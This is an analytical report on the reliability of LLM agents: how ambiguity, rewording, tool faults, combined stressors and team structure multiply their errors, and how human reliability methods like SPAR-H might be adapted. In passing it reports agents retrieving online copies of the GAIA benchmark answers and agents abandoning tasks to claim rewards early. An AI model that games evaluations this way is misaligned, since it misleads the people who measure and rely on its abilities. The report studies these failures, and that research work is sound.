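If an agent picks the intended meaning of an ambiguous instruction with probability a, and its error rate on clear instructions is e, it fails on the ambiguous instruction with probability 1 − a(1 − e). When a is 0.7, an agent with a 5% error rate on clear instructions fails 33.5% of the time, and a more careful agent with a 1% error rate fails 30.7% of the time. Ambiguity multiplies the first agent's error rate by 6.7 and the second's by 30.7, because most of the failures come from choosing the wrong meaning, which careful execution does not prevent. The formula has the same form as Swain and Guttmann's for dependence between errors.

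The share also depends on whether the agent asks questions. If the first agent asks in half of its runs and always gets a clear answer, its error rate falls from 33.5% to about 19%. To predict the error rate, an analyst needs to measure separately how often the agent guesses right, how often it asks and how well it uses the answer. Some benchmarks now score the decision to ask separately. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes one, HiL-Bench, that penalises both needless questions and failures to ask. On such a test, an agent that guesses the user's meaning correctly can still have made an error by not asking, if it had no good reason to be confident and a wrong guess would have had serious consequences.

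## What happens when wording, tools or environments change?

Casual rewording has lowered most agents' success rates more than changed data formats or brief tool faults have. The size of a change in an agent's situation is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

Machine learning researchers speak of distribution shift when a model meets situations that differ from those in its training data. The term covers very different changes. From the smallest to the largest, an agent may meet:

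- the same request in other words
- the same tool with renamed or reordered fields
- a tool that times out or returns an error
- a new version of the software it works with
- a type of task that was absent from its training

Rewording and renaming don't remove anything the agent needs. A tool fault leaves the agent without some information, at least briefly, and new software or a new type of task may require knowledge the model lacks.

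### Rewording, renaming and faults compared

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They expressed the effect of each disturbance as a ratio:

R = min(accuracy with the disturbance / accuracy without it, 1)

The researchers tested prompt robustness by having GPT-4o rewrite each request in five casual versions with typos and abbreviations. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". To test environment robustness, they changed field names (flight_number became flightNumber), time formats (14:00:00 became 2:00 PM) and the structure of tool responses. To test fault robustness, they simulated timeouts, server errors and rate limits (refusals caused by too many requests).

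The table shows the median ratio and the range across agents. The GAIA values come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench values come from the university's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which used an earlier set of 13 agents.

| Disturbance | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.82 (0.66–1.00) | 0.93 (0.74–1.00) |
| Changed formats and fields | 1.00 (0.91–1.00) | 1.00 (0.72–1.00) |
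| Tool faults | 1.00 (0.62–1.00) | 1.00 (0.81–1.00) |

Rewording did the most harm to the typical agent on both τ-bench and GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that it did less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA because an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same tool calls. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the result.

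Some of the harm may come from rewordings that changed the question. Another casual version of the Eiffel Tower question names Paris, which removes a step, and asks for "recent" instead of "most recent" census data. The study's filters removed formatting debris and very short texts, but they don't detect changes of meaning. The format changes to GAIA questions added "please", removed capitals and rewrote dates, and they did little harm. Surface changes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of rewording.

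The cap at 1 also biases the ratios downwards. If a harmless change gives an agent a ratio of 1.05 in half of all tests and 0.95 in the other half, the reported values will average 0.975. Small losses may therefore be noise, especially with only 26 tasks.

### Fewer successes and more errors

A ratio of accuracies is a multiplier on success, whereas the human methods multiply errors. If A is the accuracy without the disturbance, the error rate rises by a factor of:

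(1 − R × A) / (1 − A)

The same ratio can therefore mean very different increases in errors. Princeton University's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA, and the model's ratio for rewording was 0.91. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found almost exactly the same ratio for agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved nearly all of their tasks before the wording changed. The table compares these agents with two unnamed agents from the GAIA results.

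| Agent | Accuracy before | Ratio | Accuracy after | Error rate | Odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA | 62.8% | 0.91 | 57.1% | × 1.15 | × 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash in Gupta's test | 96.9% | 0.91 | 88.1% | × 3.8 | × 4.2 |
| A stronger GAIA agent | 68.5% | 0.77 | 52.7% | × 1.50 | × 1.9 |
| A weaker GAIA agent | 12.9% | 0.66 | 8.5% | × 1.05 | × 1.6 |

The weaker GAIA agent is more sensitive to wording than the stronger one when sensitivity is measured by the ratio of accuracies. It is hardly sensitive when measured by error rate, because it already failed 87% of the time. The gap between the two measures grows as agents improve. An agent that keeps 90% of its successes makes 1.1 times as many errors if it started at 50% accuracy, but 10.9 times as many if it started at 99%.

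Multipliers are also imprecise when error rates are small. Gupta tested 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In 160 runs with each wording, Gemini's failures rose from 5 to 19 and GPT-4o's from 8 to 18. These increases give multipliers of 3.8 and 2.25, although the two models failed about equally often after the change. The altered requests also contained irrelevant remarks and corrections partway through, so the test measured more than the effect of rewording.

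### Tool faults

The ratios for tool faults are high partly because the test was mild. Rabanser and colleagues interrupted 20% of calls, but in their pseudocode the software that injects the faults also retries each interrupted call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

Gupta injected faults into about 17.5% of calls and left the agent to handle retries. This lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and by 10 points for one that also reflects on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors and the reflecting agent from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that reflection may make faults worse, but the samples are too small to establish this.

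Gupta also compared types of fault, with 80 runs for each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete responses, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and that a variety of faults may help agents adapt, but chance could easily produce differences of two to four runs. Rate limits could still plausibly be harder to handle, because an immediate retry may fail again, and some agents abandoned the task instead of waiting.

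A fixed multiplier for tool faults would not work even if every call carried the same risk, because tasks need different numbers of calls. Suppose 2.1% of calls return a fault, the agent recovers from 90% of these faults, and each unrecovered fault makes the run fail. If the agent would fail in 10% of runs without faults, faults raise the failure rate to 10.9% for tasks with 5 calls (a multiplier of 1.09) and to 19% for tasks with 50 calls (a multiplier of 1.9). An analyst could predict the effect of faults from the fault rate per call, the number of calls and the agent's recovery rate.

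### New software and unfamiliar tasks

Larger changes to an agent's environment have been tested less. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances leave out database migrations, new versions of an API (the interface through which programs exchange data) and changes in document layout. Some evidence comes from accidents in their own software. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that a missing import, a line that loads a required program, made the agent fail every task that involved an .xlsx spreadsheet. The fault had no effect on other tasks, so its multiplier for the whole benchmark would depend only on how many tasks used spreadsheets and how often the agent would otherwise have solved them.

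Changing the scaffold can also help. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. According to *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on this test in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in the one the leaderboard had used. Part of the improvement came from corrections to the grading rather than from the new scaffold.

To measure the effect of an unfamiliar type of task, researchers need to know what the model was trained on. The experiments with small models that played video games under time pressure met this requirement because the same researchers had trained the models. At high speed, the copy trained on games that sped up lost more of its reward on new kinds of task than on familiar ones. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a commercial model because they do not know which tasks its training included.

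Public benchmarks create the opposite problem, because an agent may already have access to the answers. Princeton's researchers found many cases in which agents went straight to an online copy of the GAIA answers. They have since blocked the common copies and removed the benchmark's name from file paths that agents could see, but these changes do not remove any answers that a model memorised in training.

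Memorised answers can make an agent look sensitive to wording. Suppose an agent solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks by skill and another 20% only because it recognises the question. If rewording prevents it from recognising half of those questions, its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a ratio of 0.875, although its skill has not changed. Comparing old public questions with new ones of equal difficulty would separate the effect of memorisation from sensitivity to wording.

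### Repeated tries and close variants

New questions also make it possible to test consistency without relying on memorised answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

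The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of questions counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. All five reached 100% when one success was enough, so they could solve these problems but did not do so every time.

Requiring several correct answers could by itself produce the fall from about 97% to 86%, since a model that is right 97% of the time has an 86% chance of answering five unrelated questions correctly in a row. The fall therefore does not show that the variants are harder than the originals. To measure sensitivity to the changes, researchers would have to compare accuracy on the originals with accuracy on the variants.

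The error rates also do not estimate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because at least one of five earlier models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. The exam tests single answers and involves no tools. Its strongest lesson for agents may be that the type of input matters, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Switching an agent from a web page's text to a screenshot may therefore harm its performance more than rewording a request.

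### Differences between users

Two people can experience different error rates from exactly the same model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this argument from traditional software engineering, in which reliability depends on the operational profile, the list of tasks that a user brings and how often each occurs. The probability of failure is:

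P = p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + …

Here p is the share of the user's requests that are of one type, and e is the error probability for that type.

A model's error rate can depend heavily on the mix of questions it receives. Zhao cites GPT-4o's accuracy on two sets of reading comprehension questions, which was 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. If 90% of a user's questions are like the first set and 10% are like the second, that user would see a 12.7% error rate. A user with the opposite mix would see a 41.2% error rate, more than three times as high, even though the model and operating conditions are the same.

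Users also phrase the same request differently, and the average effect of wording can hide large effects on a few people. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. If only 1% of users write in the worst format, the average error rate barely changes, but those users may have the problem with every request.

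The number of weaknesses in an agent is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be for one person. Zhao describes a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A change in how the software is used can make a rare failure frequent, even if the software stays the same.

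Zhao proposes measuring each user group's tasks and wording, then testing on a matching sample. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the complete method on users. Its argument still matters for any table of multipliers, because a nominal error probability measured on a benchmark applies to a user only if the user's mix of tasks is similar to the benchmark's.

### Changes that users cannot see

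An agent can succeed on a request and then fail when the user repeats it unchanged. One cause is sampling, the random choice among likely next tokens. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero wherever the model allowed it, but outcomes still varied.

Server load can cause some of the remaining variation. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the calculations. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. If two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ.

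The consistency scores show how often outcomes varied. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored it as:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.60 on GAIA, so between 42% and 63% of the tasks must have had mixed outcomes. For the most consistent agents, which averaged 0.84, between 17% and 25% of tasks did. The researchers did not measure how much of this came from rounding. GAIA agents also browse the live web, where search results and pages can change between runs.

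Randomness of this kind does not always raise the average error rate, so a multiplier may not capture it. Heavy load can raise the error rate by slowing the model down. Rabanser and colleagues stopped τ-bench runs after five minutes, so a slow enough server could cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

A company may also change the service without telling its users. Zhao cites research by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Besides the model's weights, a company can change parts of the service such as the hidden instructions, the content filters, and the routing that determines which model or server handles a request.

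An ordinary user would struggle to tell whether an update had made an agent less reliable or they had just had bad luck. If an update raises the share of runs with an error from 5% to 10%, a user would need about 430 runs before it and 430 after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Updates also complicate comparisons between two operating conditions tested on different days, because the service may have changed between the tests. Alternating the conditions within the same period avoids mistaking the effect of an update for an effect of the condition.

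### One condition or many

Results from two models on τ-bench suggest that distribution shift is not a single condition. If it were, an agent sensitive to one change would tend to be sensitive to others, but these models show the opposite pattern. The figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Rewording | Changed formats and fields | Tool faults |
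|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost successes only when formats and fields changed, the one disturbance that did not harm Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-5.5's loss is small enough to be chance, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's results alone rule out a common multiplier for all three disturbances. The effect also depends on the task, since rewording reduced GPT-5.5's successes by 9% on GAIA but did not reduce them on τ-bench.

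A single multiplier would also need a measure of how far a situation is from the training data, but Rabanser and colleagues' disturbances measure distance from the original benchmark. Models learn from large amounts of informal writing, so a casual question full of abbreviations may be closer to their training data than the formal original. Programmers commonly write both flight_number and flightNumber, so neither name is clearly less familiar. Some disturbed tasks may therefore be more familiar to the model than the originals, and the cap at 1 would hide any resulting improvement.

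IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer human reliability method, treats the familiarity of a scenario as a single factor. Analysts can judge it for a control room crew because they can find out which emergencies the crew has practised. The companies that train the leading models do not publish an equivalent record of training, so outsiders can measure the effects of particular changes in wording, tools or environment but cannot place those changes on a common scale of familiarity.

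## What happens when several adverse conditions occur together?

Two adverse conditions together can harm an agent far more than the product of their separate effects predicts, but in most tested pairs the joint effect was close to that product or below it. Both findings come mainly from one experiment with six pairs of conditions. Other studies vary several conditions together, but they publish averages instead of a result for each combination, or fit a formula that assumes how the effects combine.

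### Patients who lie, withhold or ramble

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five models as doctors, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each doctor questioned a patient for up to 20 turns and then gave a diagnosis. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patient in 85 cases. The patient cooperated, showed one adverse behaviour, or showed two. For example, a withholding patient hid embarrassing facts until the doctor asked directly, and a fabricating patient reported false symptoms.

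With cooperative patients, the doctors gave a wrong diagnosis in 21.2% of runs. That rate was 43.5% when patients fabricated, 31.5% when they denied findings, 31.1% when they withheld facts, 29.4% when they dominated the conversation and 18.8% when they spoke incoherently. The table compares the observed error rates for pairs of behaviours with the rates each rule predicts from these averages.

| Patient's behaviour | Observed | Probabilities multiply | Hazards multiply | Odds multiply | Probabilities add |
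|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating, incoherent | 59.1% | 38.7% | 39.4% | 40.0% | 41.2% |
| Fabricating, withholding | 59.8% | 63.9% | 59.1% | 56.4% | 53.4% |
| Fabricating, denying | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.7% | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| Withholding, incoherent | 30.8% | 27.6% | 27.8% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| Withholding, denying | 40.0% | 46.2% | 44.7% | 43.6% | 41.4% |
| Withholding, dominant | 32.7% | 43.1% | 42.0% | 41.1% | 39.3% |

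On every scale, fabrication combined with incoherence did more harm than the product of their separate effects. Withholding did slightly more harm than the product when combined with incoherence, and less when combined with denial or dominance. When fabrication was combined with withholding or denial, the joint effect was smaller than the product on the probability scale and larger on the odds scale.

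Luo and colleagues instead report that all three pairs with fabrication did more harm than expected, while the other three pairs did about as much as expected. They calculated the expected harm by multiplying accuracies, which amounts to adding hazards. For fabrication with withholding, this predicts an error rate of 50.6%, so the observed 59.8% looks like an interaction. Multiplying the hazards predicts 59.1%, which leaves almost no interaction.

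Chance could also explain most of the gaps. Each error rate comes from 425 runs. If those runs were independent, only fabrication with incoherence would differ from the odds rule's prediction by more than two standard errors.

That exception is a serious problem for fixed multipliers because the effect of incoherent speech depended on whether the patient was also fabricating. Incoherence did no harm by itself, perhaps because incoherent patients gave long answers that revealed slightly more of the facts. An analyst who tested it alone would therefore have left it out of the reliability model. When the patient was also fabricating, incoherence lowered the accuracy of all five language models by 7 to 26 percentage points. It multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86 without fabrication and by 1.87 with it.

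One case shows how two conditions can be much worse together than separately. The patient had a harmless form of vertigo, which comes on when the head changes position and passes within minutes. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only fabricated symptoms, and again when the patient only withheld facts. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). The fabricated symptoms pointed to this diagnosis, and the patient was now hiding the facts that would have ruled it out. The error rate was zero under either condition alone, so no multiplier applied to those rates could have predicted the result.

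Withholding information and dominance may show the opposite pattern. Dominance alone raised the error rate from 21.2% to 29.4%, but when the patient was also withholding, it raised the rate only from 31.1% to 32.7%. Both behaviours limit what the doctor learns, so multiplying their effects may count the same harm twice, as the human methods do when factors overlap.

The multiplicative predictions may also be too high. Luo and colleagues kept only the cases that at least one model had diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient. If they also used those selection runs as the baseline, lucky successes would make the baseline error rate look too low, which would raise the predictions.

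### Length, format and difficulty in one grid

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, crossed more conditions. Their test at the chip maker NVIDIA, called Long-Transduction, gives a model a long list of records and asks it to transform every one. There are four tasks:

- **Arithmetic:** work out sums with 2, 4, 8 or 16 terms.
- **Sorting:** put lists of 2, 4, 8 or 16 identifiers in order.
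- **Lookup:** replace codes with words from a dictionary of 8, 32, 128 or 256 entries.
- **Tables:** rearrange rows and columns, or replace codes in the cells.

Each of the four tasks has four levels of difficulty and three input formats. In the first three tasks, the records are numbered and in order, numbered but shuffled, or in order without numbers. The table task has three different formats. The researchers tested six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting input and output together, with five documents for each combination. Each model was therefore tested on 1,440 documents (4 tasks × 3 formats × 4 difficulty levels × 6 lengths × 5 documents).

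Seven open-weight models completed the grid, and an eighth, Olmo, reached its context limit at 32,000 tokens. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. They left out closed models because these often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. The models also had no tools, although an agent with Python could do most of this work with a short program. The results therefore describe how reliably a model repeats an operation unaided, which is only one part of an agent's work.

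Accuracy here is the share of records that are exactly right. Averaged over the models, it fell by 62.8% from the shortest documents to the longest. At 128,000 tokens, removing the record numbers lowered it by 16.2% in arithmetic, 64.3% in sorting and 66.4% in lookup. The drop was smaller in arithmetic possibly because an arithmetic answer repeats the sum before giving the result, which may help the model keep its place in the list. A lookup answer contains only the words, not the codes.

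These percentages could still come from a constant multiplier on the odds of an error. If arithmetic started at 95% accuracy and sorting at 50%, losses of 16.2% and 64.3% would multiply those odds by nearly the same factor (4.9 and 4.6). Willette and colleagues show the starting accuracies only in charts, so the multipliers can't be compared precisely.

Which of two effects is larger can depend on the scale used to measure them. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, shuffled the statements in short reasoning problems and tested five small open models. Thorough shuffling lowered accuracy by 34.4 percentage points in mathematics and by 14.2 in problems that required following a chain of changes. But it multiplied the odds of an error by 6.9 in mathematics and by 9.1 in the chain problems, because the models made so few errors on the chain problems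 before the shuffling.

Long-Transduction's grid contains every combination of length, format and difficulty, so it could in principle show whether their effects multiply. Willette and colleagues do not test this, and they give the results for individual combinations only in charts, so the experiment does not yet show how the effects combine on any scale. They plan to release the data generator and scripts once the paper is accepted.

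Even the full results would need careful interpretation. Without record numbers, the scoring software matches answers to records by position, so a model that skips one record can have all its later answers marked wrong. In a longer document, a skip can affect more records, so the scoring itself can create an interaction between length and missing numbers. In one variant of the table task, the dictionaries also grew with the document, so length and difficulty did not vary independently. At the easiest level, the dictionaries held 2 adjectives and 2 nouns in the shortest documents and 16 of each in the longest.

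Errors also clustered heavily. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.6% of records wrong on average, yet it completed 41 of 240 documents without error. If errors were independent at that rate, even a 100-record document would almost never be error-free. The average covers tasks on which the model performed very differently, with 96.1% accuracy in arithmetic and 26.2% on tables.

### The same condition in different models

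The table compares models by how much the move from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplied their errors. Willette and colleagues do not report these factors, which are calculated from their published average accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Error probability | Odds of error | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% → 55.4% | × 4.9 | × 8.0 | × 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% → 44.1% | × 4.8 | × 9.6 | × 6.6 |
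| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% → 13.8% | × 3.0 | × 15 | × 5.8 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% → 3.6% | × 3.4 | × 69 | × 10 |

The multiplier is closest to constant on the hazard scale, where three of the four models fall between 5.8 and 6.6, even though Nemotron started with more than twice the error rate of the other two. Falcon, the fourth model, falls outside this range. On the probability scale, the models that started with more errors have smaller multipliers because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

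This does not prove that length multiplies hazards. It rests on four models and a scale chosen after the results were known, and averaging over such different tasks can distort any multiplier. The hazard rule also suits runs that fail after a single error, whereas this score counts each record separately, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Another grid gives much less consistent multipliers for length. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 reasoning models on logic puzzles about people whose clothes, location or taste in music keep changing. The puzzles varied in number of statements (20 to 250), difficulty (five of 10 possible levels) and the share of statements that concerned the person in the question. The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each model.

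Based on their coefficients, doubling the number of statements multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.1 for the weakest model, 4.7 for GPT-5 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's figure is partly due to a token limit, which the model reached on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles. The effect of difficulty varied less across models, with each additional level multiplying the odds by 1.2 to 1.6. From level 1 to level 10, however, this compounds to a factor of about 5 for one model and 57 for another.

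The regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that the odds multipliers for length and difficulty can be multiplied together. Kaiser and colleagues leave interactions to future work, although their grid could be used to test for them. They did find that no simple multiplier describes the effect of irrelevant statements, because most models did worst when about a quarter to a half of the statements were relevant and better when the share was lower or higher.

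Agents on realistic tasks differ just as much. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. They removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. If the scores are read as success rates, these changes on average multiplied the odds of failure on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law by 1.04 for Kimi-K3 and by 8.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the other benchmark, Toolathlon, which has long tasks across several software applications, the multipliers ranged from 1.2 to 2.5. The individual figures are rough because there were so few tasks, but a model's rank on one benchmark was almost unrelated to its rank on the other.

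Xu and colleagues' test is among the broadest of its kind, with 12 types of disturbance, but they changed only one source of information in each run. Their results therefore do not show what happens when an agent receives both a vague request and an outdated procedure.

### METR's messiness score

METR has in effect carried out a shaping-factor analysis of agents, though it does not use that term. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks on 16 features that make real work "messier" than a benchmark. These include an environment that changes by itself, irreversible mistakes, a resource that can run out and the lack of any way to check an answer. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

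The researchers predicted the success rate on each task from how long the task takes humans, then compared the messiness score with the difference between the actual and predicted rates. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in these differences.

This model adds the same 8.1 percentage points to the predicted error rate for every messiness feature. That multiplies an error rate of 5% by 2.6 but an error rate of 60% by only 1.14. The average task had 3.2 features and none had more than 8, but Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks with average messiness, the model predicts a success rate of about −1% on equally long tasks with 12 features, which is impossible. Kwa and colleagues describe the straight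 line as a rough approximation and do not test whether features add, multiply or interact.

The unit is slightly uncertain because the paper defines the excess success rate in one place as the observed rate minus the predicted rate, and in another as that difference divided by the predicted rate. Under the second definition, a feature would remove about 8.1% of the predicted successes, which is only 1.6 percentage points on a task with a predicted success rate of 20%.

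The tasks differed in many ways besides the 16 features, so the slope does not estimate the causal effect of one feature. Messier tasks were also longer, and comparing results with predicted success only partly corrects for this if the predictions are poor. Kwa and colleagues also chose features they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the slope is probably too steep for later models.

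Some of the harm seems to be common to different models. The correlation between two models' success rates on the same tasks averaged 0.71, and fell to 0.38 after the researchers adjusted for task length. If every model had its own unrelated weaknesses, the second figure would be close to zero. The remaining correlation could come from the messiness features or from anything else that makes a task unusually hard for its length.

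METR deliberately made one task messier. The task was to find a fact in a report stored among research files. The messier version gave the files and folders meaningless names, and the request no longer mentioned the "AR report". People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the report was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. The improvement could be chance, since there were only about a hundred runs in total, and the two changes were made together, so their effects can't be separated. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it is a reason not to apply human multipliers to agents.

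### Grids without a clear answer

Gupta tested reworded requests and tool faults together, but the test is too small to show how the two combine. Gupta reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash had a success rate of 84.0% under both conditions. The model failed 5 of 160 runs with the original wording and 19 of 160 with reworded requests, and half of the runs in each set had tool faults.

If 84.0% means 67 successes in 80 runs, 13 runs failed under both conditions. The other 6 of the 19 failures with rewording occurred in the 80 runs without faults. Gupta does not say how the 5 failures with the original wording divide between runs with and without faults. If 2 occurred without faults and 3 with them, multiplying probabilities predicts 6 × 3 / 2 = 9 failures under both conditions, fewer than the 13 observed. If the split was 1 and 4, it predicts 24. Moving one failure between these two groups therefore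 changes whether the joint effect was larger or smaller than the product.

*ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied both the number of dependent steps in mathematics problems and the number of unneeded tools available. It reports that tools resembling the right ones did more harm on longer chains of steps, but does not say which scale it used to measure the harm. The loss in percentage points would be larger on longer chains even if the tools multiplied the odds of an error by the same factor at every length. For example, if accuracy were 95% on short chains and 60% on long ones, multiplying the odds of an error by 1.5 would lower it to 92.7% and 50%, respectively.

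The extra tools barely affected the strongest models in that test. GPT-5 solved 99.2% of the problems with or without five extra tools, and Claude-4.6 fell from 98.4% to 97.8%. GPT-5 called a tool on only about 4% to 5% of the problems because it could do the mathematics unaided, so a condition that affects tools could not do it much harm.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured several loads together on the older GPT-4o mini, which had to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. This shows that the two loads compete, but not whether their effects add or multiply, since the number of manageable rules would fall either way.

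It is feasible to test every combination of conditions with enough runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) covers all 64 combinations of four kinds of change to an agent's situation, such as whether it could see what other agents did. It includes 84,540 runs across eight models, or about 165 runs for each combination and model. It reports whether and when an agent gave in and claimed a reward early, but not task errors. A study of the same size that counted errors could distinguish adding probabilities from multiplying them when the two predictions are 20 percentage points apart. It could not distinguish combining hazards from combining odds.

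## What should a shaping-factor model for agents contain?

A shaping-factor model for agents can keep seven of SPAR-H's eight factors, though most need new definitions. It should drop bodily fatigue, add conditions that people do not have, and base its rule for combining factors on tests of agents rather than on tradition. Suitable statistical models exist, but researchers have mostly used them to compare tasks and language models, and seldom to measure how operating conditions combine.

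### SPAR-H's factors applied to agents

The table gives the closest counterpart of each factor and rates the evidence that it affects agents' errors.

| SPAR-H factor | Counterpart in an agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Limits on tokens, steps or tool calls; an environment that keeps changing | Strong, but a limit does little harm until it cuts off necessary work |
| Stress | Threats or urgent wording in the prompt | Little average effect on accuracy; possibly more rule-breaking |
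| Complexity | Number of items to track and of dependent steps | Strong, but largely a property of the task |
| Experience and training | Similarity of the work to the model's training | Strong for small models with known training; outsiders cannot measure it for commercial models |
| Procedures | The user's request and standing instructions | Strong; the effect depends on whether the agent can ask questions |
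| Ergonomics | The scaffold, the tools and the format of their results | Mixed; a new scaffold can matter a lot, renamed fields usually little |
| Fitness for duty | None for fatigue or illness | None |
| Work processes | The way several agents divide and check the work | Strong, but the same arrangement can help or harm |

The evidence on work processes comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team, keeping the tools and total computing budget the same. On average, teams with a central coordinator succeeded more often than single agents on financial analysis (63.1% against 34.9%) but less often on planning tasks in the game Minecraft (28.2% against 56.8%). Central coordination therefore multiplied the odds of failure by 0.31 on financial analysis and by 3.3 on the planning tasks. SPAR-H rates work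 processes as good or poor for the plant as a whole, which would not work for agents because the same arrangement can help on one kind of task and hurt on another.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams without a coordinator amplify errors 17.2-fold. This number is unsuitable as a multiplier because it estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, using the tokens in the agents' records. Their other measure, the team's task error rate divided by the single agent's, gives a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

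Fatigue has no counterpart in agents because a model's weights do not change as it works. Agents do sometimes write that they are tired. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, agents could take a small reward at once or wait 20 steps for a larger one, and 19.7% of those that gave in during the last six steps cited fatigue, boredom or accumulated effort. But agents that could not see what others were doing gave such reasons more often than agents that could (13.4% against 7.7%), although the two groups gave in about equally often. An agent's statements about fatigue are therefore a poor guide to its risk of failure. Any decline over a long session is better attributed to the growing context, and an analyst who also added a fatigue factor would count the decline twice.

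### Proposals from reliability engineers

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, asked how to analyse operators who work with AI. An analyst could treat the AI as software and rate it under ergonomics, or include it under complexity or training. If people came to see it more as a colleague, which seemed like science fiction to Skogstad and colleagues at the time, it could go under teamwork. But nobody set the existing multipliers with AI in mind. They conclude that the ideal solution for a traditional analysis would be new task types and context factors made for AI.

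They study the reliability of the people, so they do not propose a list of factors for the AI's own errors, but their argument still applies to agents. SPAR-H has only two task types, diagnosis and action, and an agent does both in almost every step. It may be more useful to divide tasks by whether they reveal mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that whether an agent recovered from its first mistake depended on the task and the feedback from its environment, not on the scaffold.

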